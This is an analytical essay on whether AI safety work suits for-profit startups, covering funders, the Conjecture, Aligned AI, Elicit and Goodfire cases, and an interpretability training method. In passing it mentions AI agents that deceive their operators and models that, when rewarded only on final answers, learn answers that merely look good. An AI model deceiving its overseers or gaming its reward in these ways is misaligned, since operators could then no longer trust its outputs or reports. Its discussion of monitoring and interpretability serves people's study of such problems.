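# Are for-profit AI safety startups a good vehicle for safety work?

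## The companies, their investors and the arguments on both sides

A for-profit AI safety startup is a young company whose stated purpose is to make artificial intelligence safer. Its founders and investors own it, and it plans to support itself through sales. It might sell software that monitors AI agents for misbehaviour, or insurance for businesses that use those agents. Most older AI safety organisations are charities. Users of LessWrong and the EA Forum, two discussion sites where people worried about advanced AI do much of their arguing, continue to disagree about whether newcomers should start charities or companies.

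### Legal forms and who pays

A nonprofit has no owners. It may charge for its work, but it cannot legally sell shares, as Manifund's *Don't default to nonprofit* points out. (Manifund is a nonprofit that channels donations to projects.) An ordinary company can sell shares, and its directors answer to its shareholders. A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose, which its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' returns. People often confuse it with a "B Corp", which is only a private certification. Manifund concedes that little in the law makes a public benefit corporation put the public first, though the form gives directors some protection from their investors. A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models, whatever its legal form. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, and so are many small safety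 startups.

A nonprofit raises money from donors and usually has to ask again every three to twelve months. A startup sells shares, often to venture capital funds, which expect a few very large successes to pay for many failures. It then has to find customers before the money runs out. A public benefit corporation is funded the same way. So is a frontier lab, but only technology giants and the biggest investors can afford its computing bill, which gives them unusual leverage over it.

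Donors can deduct gifts to a charity from their taxes, and Manifund calculates what that is worth. At a 37% tax rate, a charity receives 1/(1 − 0.37), or about $1.59, for every $1 a gift costs the donor, which is 59% more than without the deduction. Manifund compares this with an assumed extra 10% chance that a company grows tenfold. The company's expected size is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 times the original, a gain of 90%. That is more than the charity's 59%, but by a smaller margin than Manifund's wording implies, and only if the 10% is right. The comparison also ignores whether the larger organisation still does the same work.

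### Capital, staff and founders

The fullest recent case for companies is *AI safety needs startups*, a 2026 post from BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety and is itself funded by philanthropy. The post starts with the money available to companies. It puts venture investment in AI at about $190 billion in 2025 and notes that one company, Flapping Airplanes, raised $180 million in a single round, roughly what some of the largest AI safety grantmakers give away in a year.

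The $190 billion figure has no source and covers all of AI, so it indicates how much money investors have for the sector but not how much of it would go to safety. The other example, Flapping Airplanes, is less relevant because the lab does capabilities research, looking for ways to train models on far less data. Investors might fund safety as readily, but the paper itself calls this a hypothesis to test.

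A co-author defended the post on LessWrong, adding that by some estimates the ratio of safety funding to capabilities funding is roughly 1 to 250, though he did not say whose estimates. He used the ratio to argue that the field should take more chances on projects that might do a lot of good, even if some of them might do harm. If the figure is roughly right, safety money is scarce, but selling shares wouldn't necessarily bring in more of it for the same kind of work.

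A better argument about money is that few people control it. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, a LessWrong post from April 2026, recalls the FTX Future Fund, which granted about $32 million to AI safety projects in six months and then collapsed with its parent company in 2022. BlueDot says a venture-backed company is safer from such shocks because it can go to another investor if one loses interest, provided it has a strong business case. Having many venture funds to approach doesn't help a nonprofit whose research nobody would buy.

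Companies can also give early employees shares, which nonprofits cannot do. This probably helps with hiring, given what AI engineers can earn elsewhere. If a company succeeds, its founders and employees can put their gains back into safety. Manifund observes that the field has its current funding because people like Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, started companies, and that the next wave of donations will come from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is true, but Facebook was never a safety company, so the argument supports making money at any kind of successful company and donating it.

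Another argument is that the field has too few founders. BlueDot Impact's *Announcing incubator week v2* says that the organisation had trained over 5,000 people and that there were not enough ambitious organisations for them to join. *AI safety needs startups* uses the example of Stripe to answer the objection that somebody would fill any profitable gap anyway. Software for taking card payments online had existed for years before Stripe made a version in 2010 that programmers found easy to use. *AI safety undervalues founders* calls for new projects more broadly. In response to the fear that fast growth would lower the field's quality, it proposes letting many people in at the start while keeping high standards for research grants and later training programmes. This approach relies on grantmakers to select for quality, whereas venture investors select for expected returns.

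### Selling safety as a product

BlueDot argues that a product spreads further than a research paper, because an executive who would never read a paper on AI risk can still approve a purchase. It lists products and services for each layer of the industry: tools for frontier labs to study what happens inside a neural network (interpretability), misuse monitoring for the app makers who build on the labs' models, guardrails for large businesses, and audits and insurance for the market as a whole. Eric Ho had published his own list of company ideas in 2023, before co-founding the interpretability company Goodfire.

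They compare AI agents to card payments. A shop's terminal, a payment processor, a card network and a bank all handle the same transaction, and each can catch fraud, so regulating only the bank would waste the other chances to catch it. An instruction to an AI agent likewise passes through several companies' software before it has any effect in the world. They add that once companies can buy a safeguard, governments can require it.

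Supporters cite three precedents: Volvo gave away its patent on the three-point seatbelt, WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for its users, and Apple keeps fingerprint data on a separate chip. These are good examples of firms spreading safety faster than regulators did. But each company was already large and made its money from something else. The examples show that a company with a popular product can add safety to it, but not that a startup can survive by selling only safety.

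Cybersecurity is the closer precedent. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, Geoff Ralston puts that industry at $300 billion and expects AI to follow the same path. Ralston ran Y Combinator, the best-known programme for new startups, from 2019 to 2022, and now runs a fund for safety companies. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* argues that companies will pay for safety when lawsuits, fines and nervous investors make the lack of it expensive. Elon Musk's company xAI, for example, restricted its Grok image generator after California's attorney general began investigating its sexualised pictures of real people. If this is right, demand depends on the law and will be strongest where there are already victims who can sue. Nobody can yet sue over a future loss of control of AI. Ralston concedes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to resolve some of the gravest dangers, including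 misaligned systems, and that these need public money and international cooperation.

### What sales measure

BlueDot writes that "revenue is a reality check." A research group can last for years by persuading grantmakers, but a company quickly finds out if nobody wants its product.

Kat Woods, who gives career advice to people in AI safety, accepts that companies move faster but still tells founders to try a nonprofit first. She argues that an organisation's effect also depends on its direction, and *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* quotes her as saying that "going fast in the wrong direction doesn't matter". She thinks donors shift a nonprofit's goals slightly towards their own idea of what does good, but customers shift a company's goals much more because they want their own problems solved and mostly don't care whether a purchase helps the world. She makes an exception for expensive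 research that the few able funders have already turned down.

Dave Orr, who has worked with nonprofits and at private companies, replied that nonprofits also struggle to direct their work well. They do things that sound good to funders, their results are hard to measure, and with yearly funding they seldom learn whether anything worked. A business, he said, gets feedback from its customers at once. Woods answered that this feedback shows whether the business helped its customers and is no evidence about AI safety. Orr then argued that selling a product and having an impact can be closely linked. An excellent test of whether an AI agent can act on its own achieves nothing if no lab adopts it, so getting labs to adopt it is part of the job. Woods granted that profit and impact are more closely aligned in some companies than in others, but worried that a test could sell well and still measure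 nothing relevant to human extinction. Both thought that most new nonprofits accomplish very little. Woods thought the typical AI company does slightly worse, because it adds to the danger.

I̶t seems to me

 that Woods is right about what revenue measures and Orr is right about adoption. Manifund gives the economic reason. Companies earn money from goods that a seller can withhold from people who don't pay. A lower chance of catastrophe is not such a good, since everyone gets it whether they paid or not. Sales therefore track safety only where the buyer's own risk and the public's risk run together. A bank that buys a tool to catch its AI agents' errors may also catch an agent that deceives its operators, but the bank pays for the first and will judge the tool by it. Apollo Research's *The case for AGI safety products* claims that some tools do both jobs well enough to build companies on.

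Manifund also names work that fits badly with sales, including research for publication, public advocacy and watchdogs that would have to take money from the labs they watch. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, described the general problem in a 2026 conversation with Manifund's Austin Chen, which Chen published: "capturable value very rarely equals the full value you provide". He added that an organisation still has to capture some of that value to exist.

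### Faster labs and drifting companies

Some critics object even to safety products that work. One commenter on BlueDot's post argued that AI's faults, including misalignment, are an important brake on its use, and that a lab with a new alignment technique will race harder, leaving the risk unchanged. A co-author replied that money and national security drive the race, and that labs would race with or without alignment research.

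That reply addresses the labs' motives, but the commenter's point was also about what the labs would be able to do. Ralston agrees with the commenter on this in his sales pitch, where he writes that without work on AI's risks "the acceleration everyone wants will stall", and that safety startups will enable adoption as a side effect. He counts this as a benefit, but anyone who thinks slower adoption gives researchers more time should count it as a drawback, especially for products that fix the everyday faults holding customers back.

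The usual defence is that safety startups advance capabilities very little. In *There Should Be More Alignment-Driven Startups*, a post written with colleagues at the software consultancy AE Studio, Vaniver notes that far more people work on capabilities than on alignment, so a safety startup's accidental contribution would be comparatively tiny. In the comments he guessed that voluntary restraint by safety-minded people slows capabilities by at most 5% and probably halves safety progress. The post also cites AE Studio's survey of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the statement that alignment research should not be done if it has some probability of advancing capabilities. But "some probability" includes very small ones, so a researcher could reject that statement and still oppose a company whose main product makes agents more capable.

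*What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?* raises the harder case of a startup that shortens timelines slightly while working on a core problem of controlling superhuman AI. Habryka replied in the discussion that almost all startups are good for the world, and that the few harmful ones bet on building very powerful AI or speeding up AI research. He added that people in this community are unusually prone to making such bets because they expect powerful AI sooner than others do, and so see a chance to make money from it that others have missed.

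This relates to mission drift, an organisation's gradual move from its stated purpose towards whatever its funders or customers reward. Another commenter on BlueDot's post wrote that AI safety companies "almost inevitably devolve into making things worse". The author replied that he did not know of enough examples to call it a pattern, though he had conceded in the post that many startups with a strong safety thesis "will drift into pure capabilities work or adjacent markets". He argued that drift can be healthy when the original mission was a mistake. That is a reasonable defence if a monitoring company discovers that its customers need a different monitor, but not if its new product is a more powerful agent. When Seldon Labs, a programme for young safety companies, applied for money on Manifund, it listed drift away from safety-critical problems among the ways it could fail. Marius Hobbhahn,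 who heads Apollo Research, has warned that the decisions that lead to drift are easy to rationalise one at a time.

Nobody in these exchanges tallied the outcomes of for-profit safety companies. Conjecture, Aligned AI and Elicit are among the few old enough to provide evidence, but the argument has mostly relied on two much larger companies.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a commitment to safety and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. By 2024, according to *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, it had dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its tax filing, and roughly half of its safety researchers left that year. Critics of for-profit safety companies cite this as an example of what happens when safety organisations commercialise. But OpenAI's original nonprofit status did not prevent these changes, so the case also suggests that legal form can't be relied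 on to keep an organisation committed to safety.

Anthropic is the better example for the critics, because it was a company from the start. Its founders meant to build models close to the state of the art without racing ahead. It now competes to build the most advanced models, and by February 2026 investors valued it at $380 billion. Defenders point to what its position has let it do. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?* cites its refusal to remove safeguards when the US government demanded it, with a $200 million contract at stake. BlueDot's article takes a similar view of Anthropic's stand on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but leaves open whether the company has done more good than harm.

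Both precedents are frontier labs, so they are only a limited guide for a founder with a monitoring tool. A lab has to raise billions to stay competitive, and whoever supplies the money and the computers gains influence over it. A ten-person software company can survive on a few customers, so it faces less of this pressure, though how much less depends a good deal on who invested in it.

### The funds and incubators

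A handful of investors now specialise in these companies. Ralston's Safe AI Fund invests $100,000 in each startup. It also offers weekly office hours with Ralston and introductions to larger investors, according to the listing *Safe Artificial Intelligence Fund*. In *Accelerating Safely*, Ralston says he wants tools for alignment and interpretability, as well as better information security, forecasting, early warning of new pathogens and aids for negotiating treaties. One company in the portfolio verifies where in the world an AI model is running. Another protects small businesses from hackers, which is useful but has little to do with the risk of losing control of AI.

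Juniper Ventures, a San Francisco firm that launched its first fund in 2024, backs what it calls AI assurance. The Norwegian certification company DNV put $2.5 million into Juniper's second fund, which first invested in Apollo Research, in a startup that verifies the identity of people and AI agents, and in a lab that builds private AI systems for sensitive data. Juniper also mentors researchers through the training programme MATS, and its use of "assurance" is broad. MATS's *Juniper Ventures* page lists audits and interpretability among the firm's interests, but also energy, hardware and compute, which every AI developer wants more of. Lionheart Ventures, founded in 2019, makes seed investments in safe AI and mental health technology. AI Ecosystem's *Lionheart Ventures Investors* entry describes the firm's purpose as reducing civilisational risk while earning attractive returns.

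At BlueDot's Incubator Week, pairs of possible co-founders spend five days on a problem in AI safety. The best pitches win up to $200,000 in grants, so BlueDot needs no return. The programme's 50 past participants have raised more than $10 million from other sources. The questions and answers on BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* page are much less favourable to companies than BlueDot's blog post. They say a nonprofit is in many cases the best fit for AI safety work, and that the incentives of impact and business line up only "in rare cases".

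That admission stands out because most people who make the case for companies stand to gain from it. Ralston's fund and Juniper earn money only if safety startups grow. Someone who was building a safety company co-wrote BlueDot's post. AE Studio's post invited investors to ask about deals, and Vaniver disclosed that he and his husband held a stake in OpenAI. Manifund runs an incubator called Surplus. In *Surplus*, Austin Chen (2026) tells applicants committed to a nonprofit that they might get a grant, "but we'll try to argue you out of this". These interests don't refute their arguments, but their estimates of how often profit and safety coincide deserve somewhat less weight.

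The Safe AI Fund's terms show where investor pressure comes from. The fund invests through a SAFE ("simple agreement for future equity"), which Y Combinator's *The SAFE* describes as the standard way startups raise money. The investor pays now and receives shares later, usually when the company first sells shares at a set price. A cap sets the highest company value at which the money converts into shares. Granted AI, a funding directory, lists the fund's cap as $10 million "post-money", meaning the value includes the investment. So $100,000 buys 1% of the company, or somewhat more if the first share sale values it below the cap.

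For that 1% to return $10 million, the company must be worth $1 billion, assuming no dilution (the shrinking of early stakes as the company issues new shares to later investors). If the company sold a fifth of itself in each of four later rounds, the fund's stake would shrink to 0.8⁴ of its 1%, or about 0.41%, and the company would have to be worth about $2.4 billion.

If a safety company sells a good product to a few dozen customers and is then bought for $30 million, a founder who still owns a third of it gets $10 million. The fund gets $300,000 at most. It has invested at least $2.5 million across more than 25 companies, so it would need eight or nine such sales to break even. A single billion-dollar company would return about $10 million, four times that investment. The fund can therefore do well even if most of its companies fail, and a modest success makes little difference to its returns.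 Surplus takes 5% for the same $100,000, because its cap is $2 million, so it would make $10 million from a company worth $200 million. These figures stay the same if the company becomes a public benefit corporation.

A commenter on AE Studio's post warned that founders, who have only one company, often adopt the risk appetite of funders who hold a portfolio. The pressure also affects which product founders build. If the tool that would most reduce the danger has five possible customers, all frontier labs, and a general tool for making AI agents reliable has fifty thousand, only the general tool can plausibly lead to a billion dollars.

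A startup can also pay investors back by selling itself to a much larger company. Another commenter on the same post, who worked at an AI startup, thought this was the more likely route for alignment companies. He reasoned that if AI beyond human level is three to five years away, the largest developers will soon be desperate for alignment staff and techniques. He also recognized that a company hoping to be bought for its knowledge has a reason to stop publishing it.

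## Conjecture, Aligned AI and Elicit: three early attempts

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded Conjecture in London in March 2022 to do alignment research with investors' money. Four years later Leahy announced that it was winding down. Conjecture is the best documented of the early attempts because its founders were unusually open about why they chose to start a company and what went wrong in the first months.

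### From EleutherAI to a company

Leahy was already known for EleutherAI, which he, Black and Leo Gao had started in July 2020. It was a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to build an open copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model. In June 2021 they released GPT-J, then the largest open model of that kind.

This was an odd thing for people worried about AI to do, and Leahy defended it in a 2022 interview with Michaël Trazzi on the podcast The Inside View. He reckoned that 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published its paper, because every capable lab then knew that such a model was possible. Open copies then gave safety researchers something to study. He also said that EleutherAI had been the first to discover two ways of making models more capable and had kept them quiet. One was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model is made to write out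 its reasoning before it answers. The 99% is a guess, and Leahy allowed that releasing GPT-J might have been a mistake, though he didn't think it was.

EleutherAI struggled to get boring work done. Volunteers liked training models, but nobody wanted to come home from a job and spend two hours on a bug, so bugs went unfixed. Leahy compared running the group to herding cats. In autumn 2021 Nat Friedman, then head of GitHub, gave EleutherAI some money, met Leahy in Germany and asked whether he had ever thought of starting a company.

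### Why investors, and on what terms

Friedman became a backer. The launch notice, *We are Conjecture, a new alignment research startup*, also lists Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison, AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, and FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried.

The day after the launch, LessWrong readers questioned the founders in the thread *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup* (adamShimi, 2022). The researcher Ethan Perez asked why they needed products when donors seemed to have plenty of money. Leahy answered that the donors had attached more strings than the venture capitalists. He said Conjecture wanted an eight-digit sum (at least $10 million) at once, and charitable funders did not usually give that much to an unproven team with unusual ideas. He added that Conjecture would change its strategy if the big donors offered $200 million a year for alignment work.

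Leahy found investors less intrusive than donors, the reverse of what critics of for-profit safety work would predict, but he was speaking weeks after the company started. Investors who have just bought shares in a promising team have little reason to interfere, and he said his were looking for progress more than profit. In the Trazzi interview he gave two further reasons for choosing a for-profit, easier hiring and continuing income, and complained that effective altruists treat the nonprofit as the default and make everyone else justify themselves.

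The income was supposed to pay for research on a scale that donors weren't offering. Within five years, Leahy wanted to be able to use a billion dollars to fund many teams of three to ten people, each trying a different approach to alignment. The money would come from business software sold by subscription, which a separate team would build so that the researchers weren't distracted. He didn't yet know what the software would do, but he expected that part to be easy because "the economic opportunities are falling from the sky like candy".

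Another reader pointed out that Conjecture's website called it an "artificial general intelligence company" while promising to avoid a race, and asked how it would prove to other labs that it wasn't competing. Leahy agreed that the wording was overzealous and said he knew of no proof beyond stating the company's values and acting on them. The worry was reasonable, since Conjecture meant to train models close to the state of the art, partly for its products. Leahy also thought that making a model more aligned almost always makes it stronger, so Conjecture would keep results secret by default. Staff would publish a result only after deciding it was safe to do so, and nobody would lose standing for asking to hold something back.

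Conjecture's founders kept a supermajority of the voting shares. Leahy held the only board seat, would have a triple vote if the board grew, and pledged to stay in control. When a reader asked what would keep the company honest if it built a safe and very powerful AI first, he replied that people have no reliable way to guarantee their good intentions to each other, and pointed to his record.

Under that arrangement, investors have no votes, so they can't order the company to drop its research. But the arrangement gives nobody the power to correct the founders, and it has no effect on customers.

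### The first eight months

In November 2022, Conjecture (2022) published a harsh review of its own work. The founders wrote that most of the company's efforts "have not made meaningful progress on the alignment problem".

Conjecture's main interpretability project concerned polysemanticity, the tendency of a single artificial neuron to respond to several unrelated things, which makes neurons a poor unit for explaining a network. The team proposed using polytopes instead, which are roughly regions of possible inputs within which the network behaves like a simple linear function. Polytopes were less polysemantic than neurons, but the founders saw no clear way to use this to understand a network better, and called its practical value negligible for the time being. A popular essay on how to think about models like GPT had helped newcomers more than experienced researchers. Refine, an incubator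 for independent alignment researchers, took five people and failed to produce the radically new research agendas it was meant to produce.

The passage on fundraising matters most for the argument about companies. The founders had first approached the established alignment funders, which took much longer than they expected and used up senior staff's time. Worse, they had spent a few months making their research easier for those funders to understand, a drift towards donors that slowed the research down. In hindsight they thought they should have built products earlier and raised more venture capital. This is one company's account, and a team that had failed to win large grants might be inclined to blame the process. But the founders were also admitting their own mistake, which makes the account more believable.

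By then they had set up a product arm called Lemma Labs to build many demonstrations quickly and see which ones people liked.

### Cognitive emulation and the search for customers

In February 2023 Conjecture announced a new main research plan, cognitive emulation, which aims to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs" (announcement reproduced on Longterm Wiki). A system is boundable if its makers can say in advance what it will not be able to do. The founders thought building such systems would be much easier than giving a very powerful AI good values, and a useful step towards doing so.

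Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* contrasts the plan with the usual approach, in which a developer trains one model to be as general and powerful as possible, turns it into an agent, and gives it tools and open access to the world. Suppose a business wants its contracts checked. Under the usual approach, a general agent would do the whole job. Under cognitive emulation, programmers would split the job into steps. One model would be trained to find clauses, ordinary code would compare them with a list, and another model would draft a note. A person could read the output of each step, and no single part could do much beyond its own task.

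It's a sensible way to build software, and it gave Conjecture something to sell. In 2024 Conjecture's *Applications* page offered to build such tools with large businesses. Its later product, Tactics, was a way of programming with language models, and the *Tactics* page promised reliability and the ability to review every step. In August 2025 that page was still advertising for partners, almost three years after the product work began, which suggests that the work had not yet produced the results Conjecture hoped for.

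The plan itself may be part of the difficulty. A customer who wants contracts checked will compare Tactics with a general agent from a frontier lab, and the labs kept improving their agents. The feature that matters for safety is that Tactics can't do other things, which is of little benefit to the customer. Even a successful Conjecture would have protected the public only if other developers had stopped building unbounded systems.

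Outsiders were unimpressed by the research too. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, posted anonymously on LessWrong and the EA Forum in 2023, judged that Refine had failed, faulted the quality of Conjecture's research and questioned Leahy's character and trustworthiness. By its count, Conjecture had grown from four staff in late 2021 to at least 22. One commenter, who considered Leahy a colleague, was unconvinced by the attack on his character but agreed about the research. He said that only a few posts, including the one on polytopes, had met his expectations, and wondered whether the cause was the secrecy policy, the usual troubles of a startup or the difficulty of the subject.

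The critics' comments on Conjecture's research mostly repeated what the founders had written about themselves seven months earlier. Their more interesting criticism was of its secrecy, because Conjecture withheld results to avoid advancing capabilities and so gave outsiders little evidence that it had any results to withhold. A safety company that takes the risk of advancing capabilities seriously will find it harder to earn the trust of donors and recruits, and probably of customers.

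### Leahy's turn to regulation

When Conjecture began, Leahy had little hope for politics. In a LessWrong comment from around the launch, he wrote that he was not very optimistic about alignment, but was even more pessimistic about anything that needed people to coordinate on a large scale. Technical work appealed to him partly because it might get around that problem. He also told Trazzi that the people running the labs were overwhelmingly reasonable, and took it as a good sign that Sam Altman of OpenAI answered his messages.

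The November 2022 review records the first change. The founders wrote that they had been "initially dismissive" of coordination, but that their opinion had shifted a lot since March because other alignment labs had been keener to cooperate than they expected. By coordination they meant workshops and debates among researchers, and they did not mention laws.

Leahy began campaigning for regulation in 2023. In March he signed the open letter asking labs to pause training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That autumn, around the time of the UK government's AI Safety Summit, he worked with ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against developing superintelligence, to press governments for a pause. He also accused the big AI companies of trying to escape regulation. By April 2024 he was comparing letting large technology companies police AI to asking oil companies to solve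 climate change. *The Compendium*, which he wrote with Alfour and others later that year, argued that technical safety research was far behind and that the public and governments would have to stop the AI race.

In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) published *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, a plan for Conjecture for 2025 and after. It opens by predicting that AI on its current path will become able to replace all of humanity, and that "we are unlikely to survive such a transition". It then says that risks can be managed and describes what the company would build. As one LessWrong reader understood it, programmers would start with small, well-tested ways of combining calls to language models, then add ways to store and track knowledge, and perhaps end with a readable imitation of human thinking.

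Leahy published a retrospective on Conjecture in March 2026, saying that the company was winding down and that his next job would be US director of ControlAI, which he already advised. ControlAI aims to prevent the risk of extinction "by prohibiting the development of superintelligent AI", according to its *Superintelligent AI* page.

His statements since then are mostly about who gets to decide. In a 2026 episode of the Modern CTO podcast, *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he complained that companies without democratic oversight already choose how people meet and talk to each other. He said the same thing was happening with AI, and that this time the companies did not know how to control what they were building. *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, August 2026) summarises an interview in which Leahy called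 for superintelligence to be illegal worldwide. By Ashby's account, he argued that it makes no difference which country builds it first, because superintelligence is "not a weapon or tool" and would destroy its makers.

His view of the danger has hardly changed. In 2022 he already took seriously the possibility of dangerous AI within five years and doubted that anyone would solve alignment in that time. He also said then that almost anyone holding an aligned AI would be a tremendous win, but he called that a "top .1% scenario", so it doesn't contradict what he says now about unaligned AI. He did change his mind about coordination, which he used to think was close to hopeless and now works on full time.

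His view of companies seems to have changed mainly in emphasis. For more than two years he ran a startup while campaigning for regulation, and the two fit together, since careful products are of limited use while somebody else is free to build careless ones. The companies he attacks in these interviews are the ones trying to build superintelligence. A startup that sells monitoring software is a different sort of business, so his move to ControlAI is not clearly a verdict against for-profit safety work.

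### Aligned AI

In the same period, Stuart Armstrong left Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to found Aligned AI with Rebecca Gorman. They chose to start a company because they wanted industry to use alignment research and thought this more likely if the research arrived as a product. Gorman compared such tools to engineers' design software, but engineers would buy that software even if it did nothing for safety, because it saves them work. To sell, an alignment tool also has to save somebody work, or a regulator has to require it.

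Aligned AI's best-known result uses a simple video game, CoinRun. During training the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so an agent can score perfectly by learning either "get the coin" or "run to the right". When the coin is moved, ordinary agents tend to run past it. Aligned AI's method has the agent work out the different goals that would fit its training, so that it can tell them apart in a new situation. In 2023 the company reported that its agent reached the moved coin more often than earlier agents had. CoinRun presents a real alignment problem on a small scale, but this work is a long way from anything a business would pay for.

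By 2025 Armstrong, Gorman and their colleagues were publishing on a filter with a clearer market among chatbot operators. It uses a second language model to check each prompt for signs of manipulation before a chatbot answers it. Whether this counts as drift depends on how much of the original problem the filter addresses. It probably addresses rather little, since it guards against users, while the CoinRun work was about the goals the AI itself pursues.

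### Elicit

Elicit, an AI research assistant that finds scientific papers and extracts their findings, began inside a nonprofit called Ought. Ought's safety argument was close to the one Conjecture arrived at later. If developers reward an AI only for its final answers, it may learn to produce answers that merely look good. Ought proposed building systems out of steps that people can understand, and checking those steps. Literature review was a good place to try this because a researcher can check a summary against the paper.

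In 2023 Elicit became a separate public benefit corporation, which allowed it to sell shares, and raised $9 million. It raised another $22 million in early 2025, at a valuation of about $100 million. That makes it a respectable business by the standards of this field, though small compared with the billion dollars Leahy had hoped to spend.

Elicit still partly serves its original aim. It shows users the passages behind its claims, which is a modest version of the original idea, and better tools for weighing evidence may help with many things, including AI policy. But its users pay for quicker literature reviews. The larger hope was that a working example would persuade AI developers to supervise reasoning step by step. Despite Elicit's popularity, much of the industry has instead trained its "reasoning" models largely by rewarding correct final answers.

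### Revenue, survival and drift

Elicit found the clearest market of the three, but its customers wanted something only loosely connected to AI risk. Conjecture stayed much closer to its purpose but did not last. This is roughly what we would expect from Kat Woods's argument about customers. It fits less well with the claim that safety companies almost inevitably end up making things worse, since nothing in Conjecture's history suggests that investors pushed it into a race, and its founders kept enough votes to refuse. Their control protected the mission from shareholders but did not bring in income. The original plan was to fund large-scale alignment research with profits from ordinary software, but it was never properly tested because the large profits didn't come.

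Three companies are too few to show how often any of this happens, and these three are known partly because their founders wrote a lot on forums. There is also no matching set of nonprofits to compare them with. Ought's donors might have lost interest in Elicit if it had stayed a nonprofit project, and a nonprofit Conjecture might have published the same papers and closed sooner. All three companies also started with a research idea and then looked for customers, at a time when few businesses were using AI agents that could do much harm. A company that starts with a customer who already has the problem it wants to solve is in a better position, and there are more such customers in 2026 than there were in 2022.

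## Goodfire and the sale of interpretability research

Eric Ho co-founded RippleMatch, a recruiting software company that served about a tenth of the Fortune 500, and left it in 2023 because he was worried about catastrophic risks from AI. That December he posted *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* on LessWrong. The post lists eleven products and services that a safety company might sell.

Based on finance and cybersecurity, Ho guessed that businesses would eventually spend 4% to 9% of their AI budgets on risk and compliance. He thought many alignment startups would have to begin with short-term problems and could turn to long-term ones later, from a stronger position. Interpretability software came near the end of his list. He said the field was at an early stage, and imagined selling to researchers and to companies that had to explain their models' decisions, perhaps because a regulator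 required it. As far as he could tell, the frontier labs wanted to buy only red-teaming (attacks on a model to find its weaknesses), evaluations and labelled data.

He also thought it was hard to advance safety without making AI more capable or easier to deploy, and he preferred advancing safety and capabilities together to advancing capabilities alone. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research warned him in the comments that a company founded to test the most dangerous models might drift towards testing ordinary ones, because few developers build the most dangerous models and many more customers have ordinary ones.

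### From seed round to $1.25 billion

In 2024 Ho founded Goodfire in San Francisco with Dan Balsam, who was RippleMatch's founding engineer, and Tom McGrath, who had started the team at DeepMind that reverse-engineers neural networks. Deng (2024), in *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, described the company as a public benefit corporation that aimed to reduce catastrophic risks by helping developers understand and edit their models. Juniper Ventures was among the smaller investors.

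The next round raised $50 million in 2025. Menlo Ventures led it and Anthropic took part, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, which quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling this kind of research "among the best bets" for making AI understandable. In February 2026 investors put in another $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The three rounds total $207 million, more than six times the FTX Future Fund's grants to AI safety. For interpretability at least, BlueDot was right that venture investors can supply money on a scale that donors rarely do.

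Goodfire's first product, Ember, gave programmers online access to the internal workings of open models such as Llama 3.3 70B. Its current product, Silico, is an AI agent for research. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a user gives Silico a question about a model, and it plans the experiments, runs them across many computers and returns results the user can inspect. Goodfire markets versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision.

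Much of the work has been in science. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation, used Goodfire's tools to study Evo 2, its model of DNA. Goodfire also studied the internals of Prima Mente's model of chemical changes to DNA that affect how genes behave, and found a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*, the announcement of the 2026 round, also lists the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft as partners.

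By then scientific discovery was one of the company's two main lines of work, although the 2024 announcement hadn't mentioned it. An Alzheimer's test would be valuable, but it would do little to reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Both lines use the same methods, though, so income from biology can pay for better interpretability tools. Conjecture's original plan had no such link between its products and its research.

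### Choosing what a model learns

Goodfire's other line of work, which it calls intentional design, has caused most of the argument about the company. McGrath set it out in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, published on the day of the $150 million announcement. Developers currently train a model, test it, adjust the training and try again. McGrath wants them to see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts of that learning to keep.

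This depends on being able to read the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes a text. A tool called a sparse autoencoder breaks those activations down into many separate directions, or features, and researchers use AI to label the concept that each one seems to represent. During training, an algorithm works out how the model's internals should change to fit the current example better. This is the gradient. Goodfire measures how strongly the gradient pushes on each feature:

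score of feature i = average over all positions t of aᵢ(t) × (dᵢ · g(t))

Here aᵢ(t) is how active the feature is at position t in the text, dᵢ is the feature's direction, and g(t) is the gradient at that position. A score far from zero means training on the example would strongly affect the feature.

McGrath's example is a text in which the model does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. Training on many such texts makes the model better at arithmetic but also makes it talk like a pirate all the time. The scores show both effects, along with accidental ones such as a tendency to begin sentences with "So". If a user complains about the pirate talk, the developer can find the features with matching labels and leave those changes out. McGrath imagines that a language model with a written set of principles could eventually make this choice for every training example.

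Deleting the pirate directions from the gradient doesn't work, because training on the texts still rewards pirate talk and the model learns another way to represent it. McGrath's principle is to avoid fighting the training process in this way. He writes that other algorithms can do the selection, but so far they have shaped only fairly simple behaviours.

He also expects the approach to let models learn from far fewer examples and get much more out of the same computing power. Both would be large gains in capabilities. Ho's 2023 position allows for this, but anyone who objects to capabilities spillover has more reason to worry about this approach than about a tool that only monitors a finished model.

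### The hallucination experiment

Goodfire's first demonstration was to reduce hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (2026) describes the method, which the researchers applied to Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small open model from Google. They used probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's activations whether some property is present.

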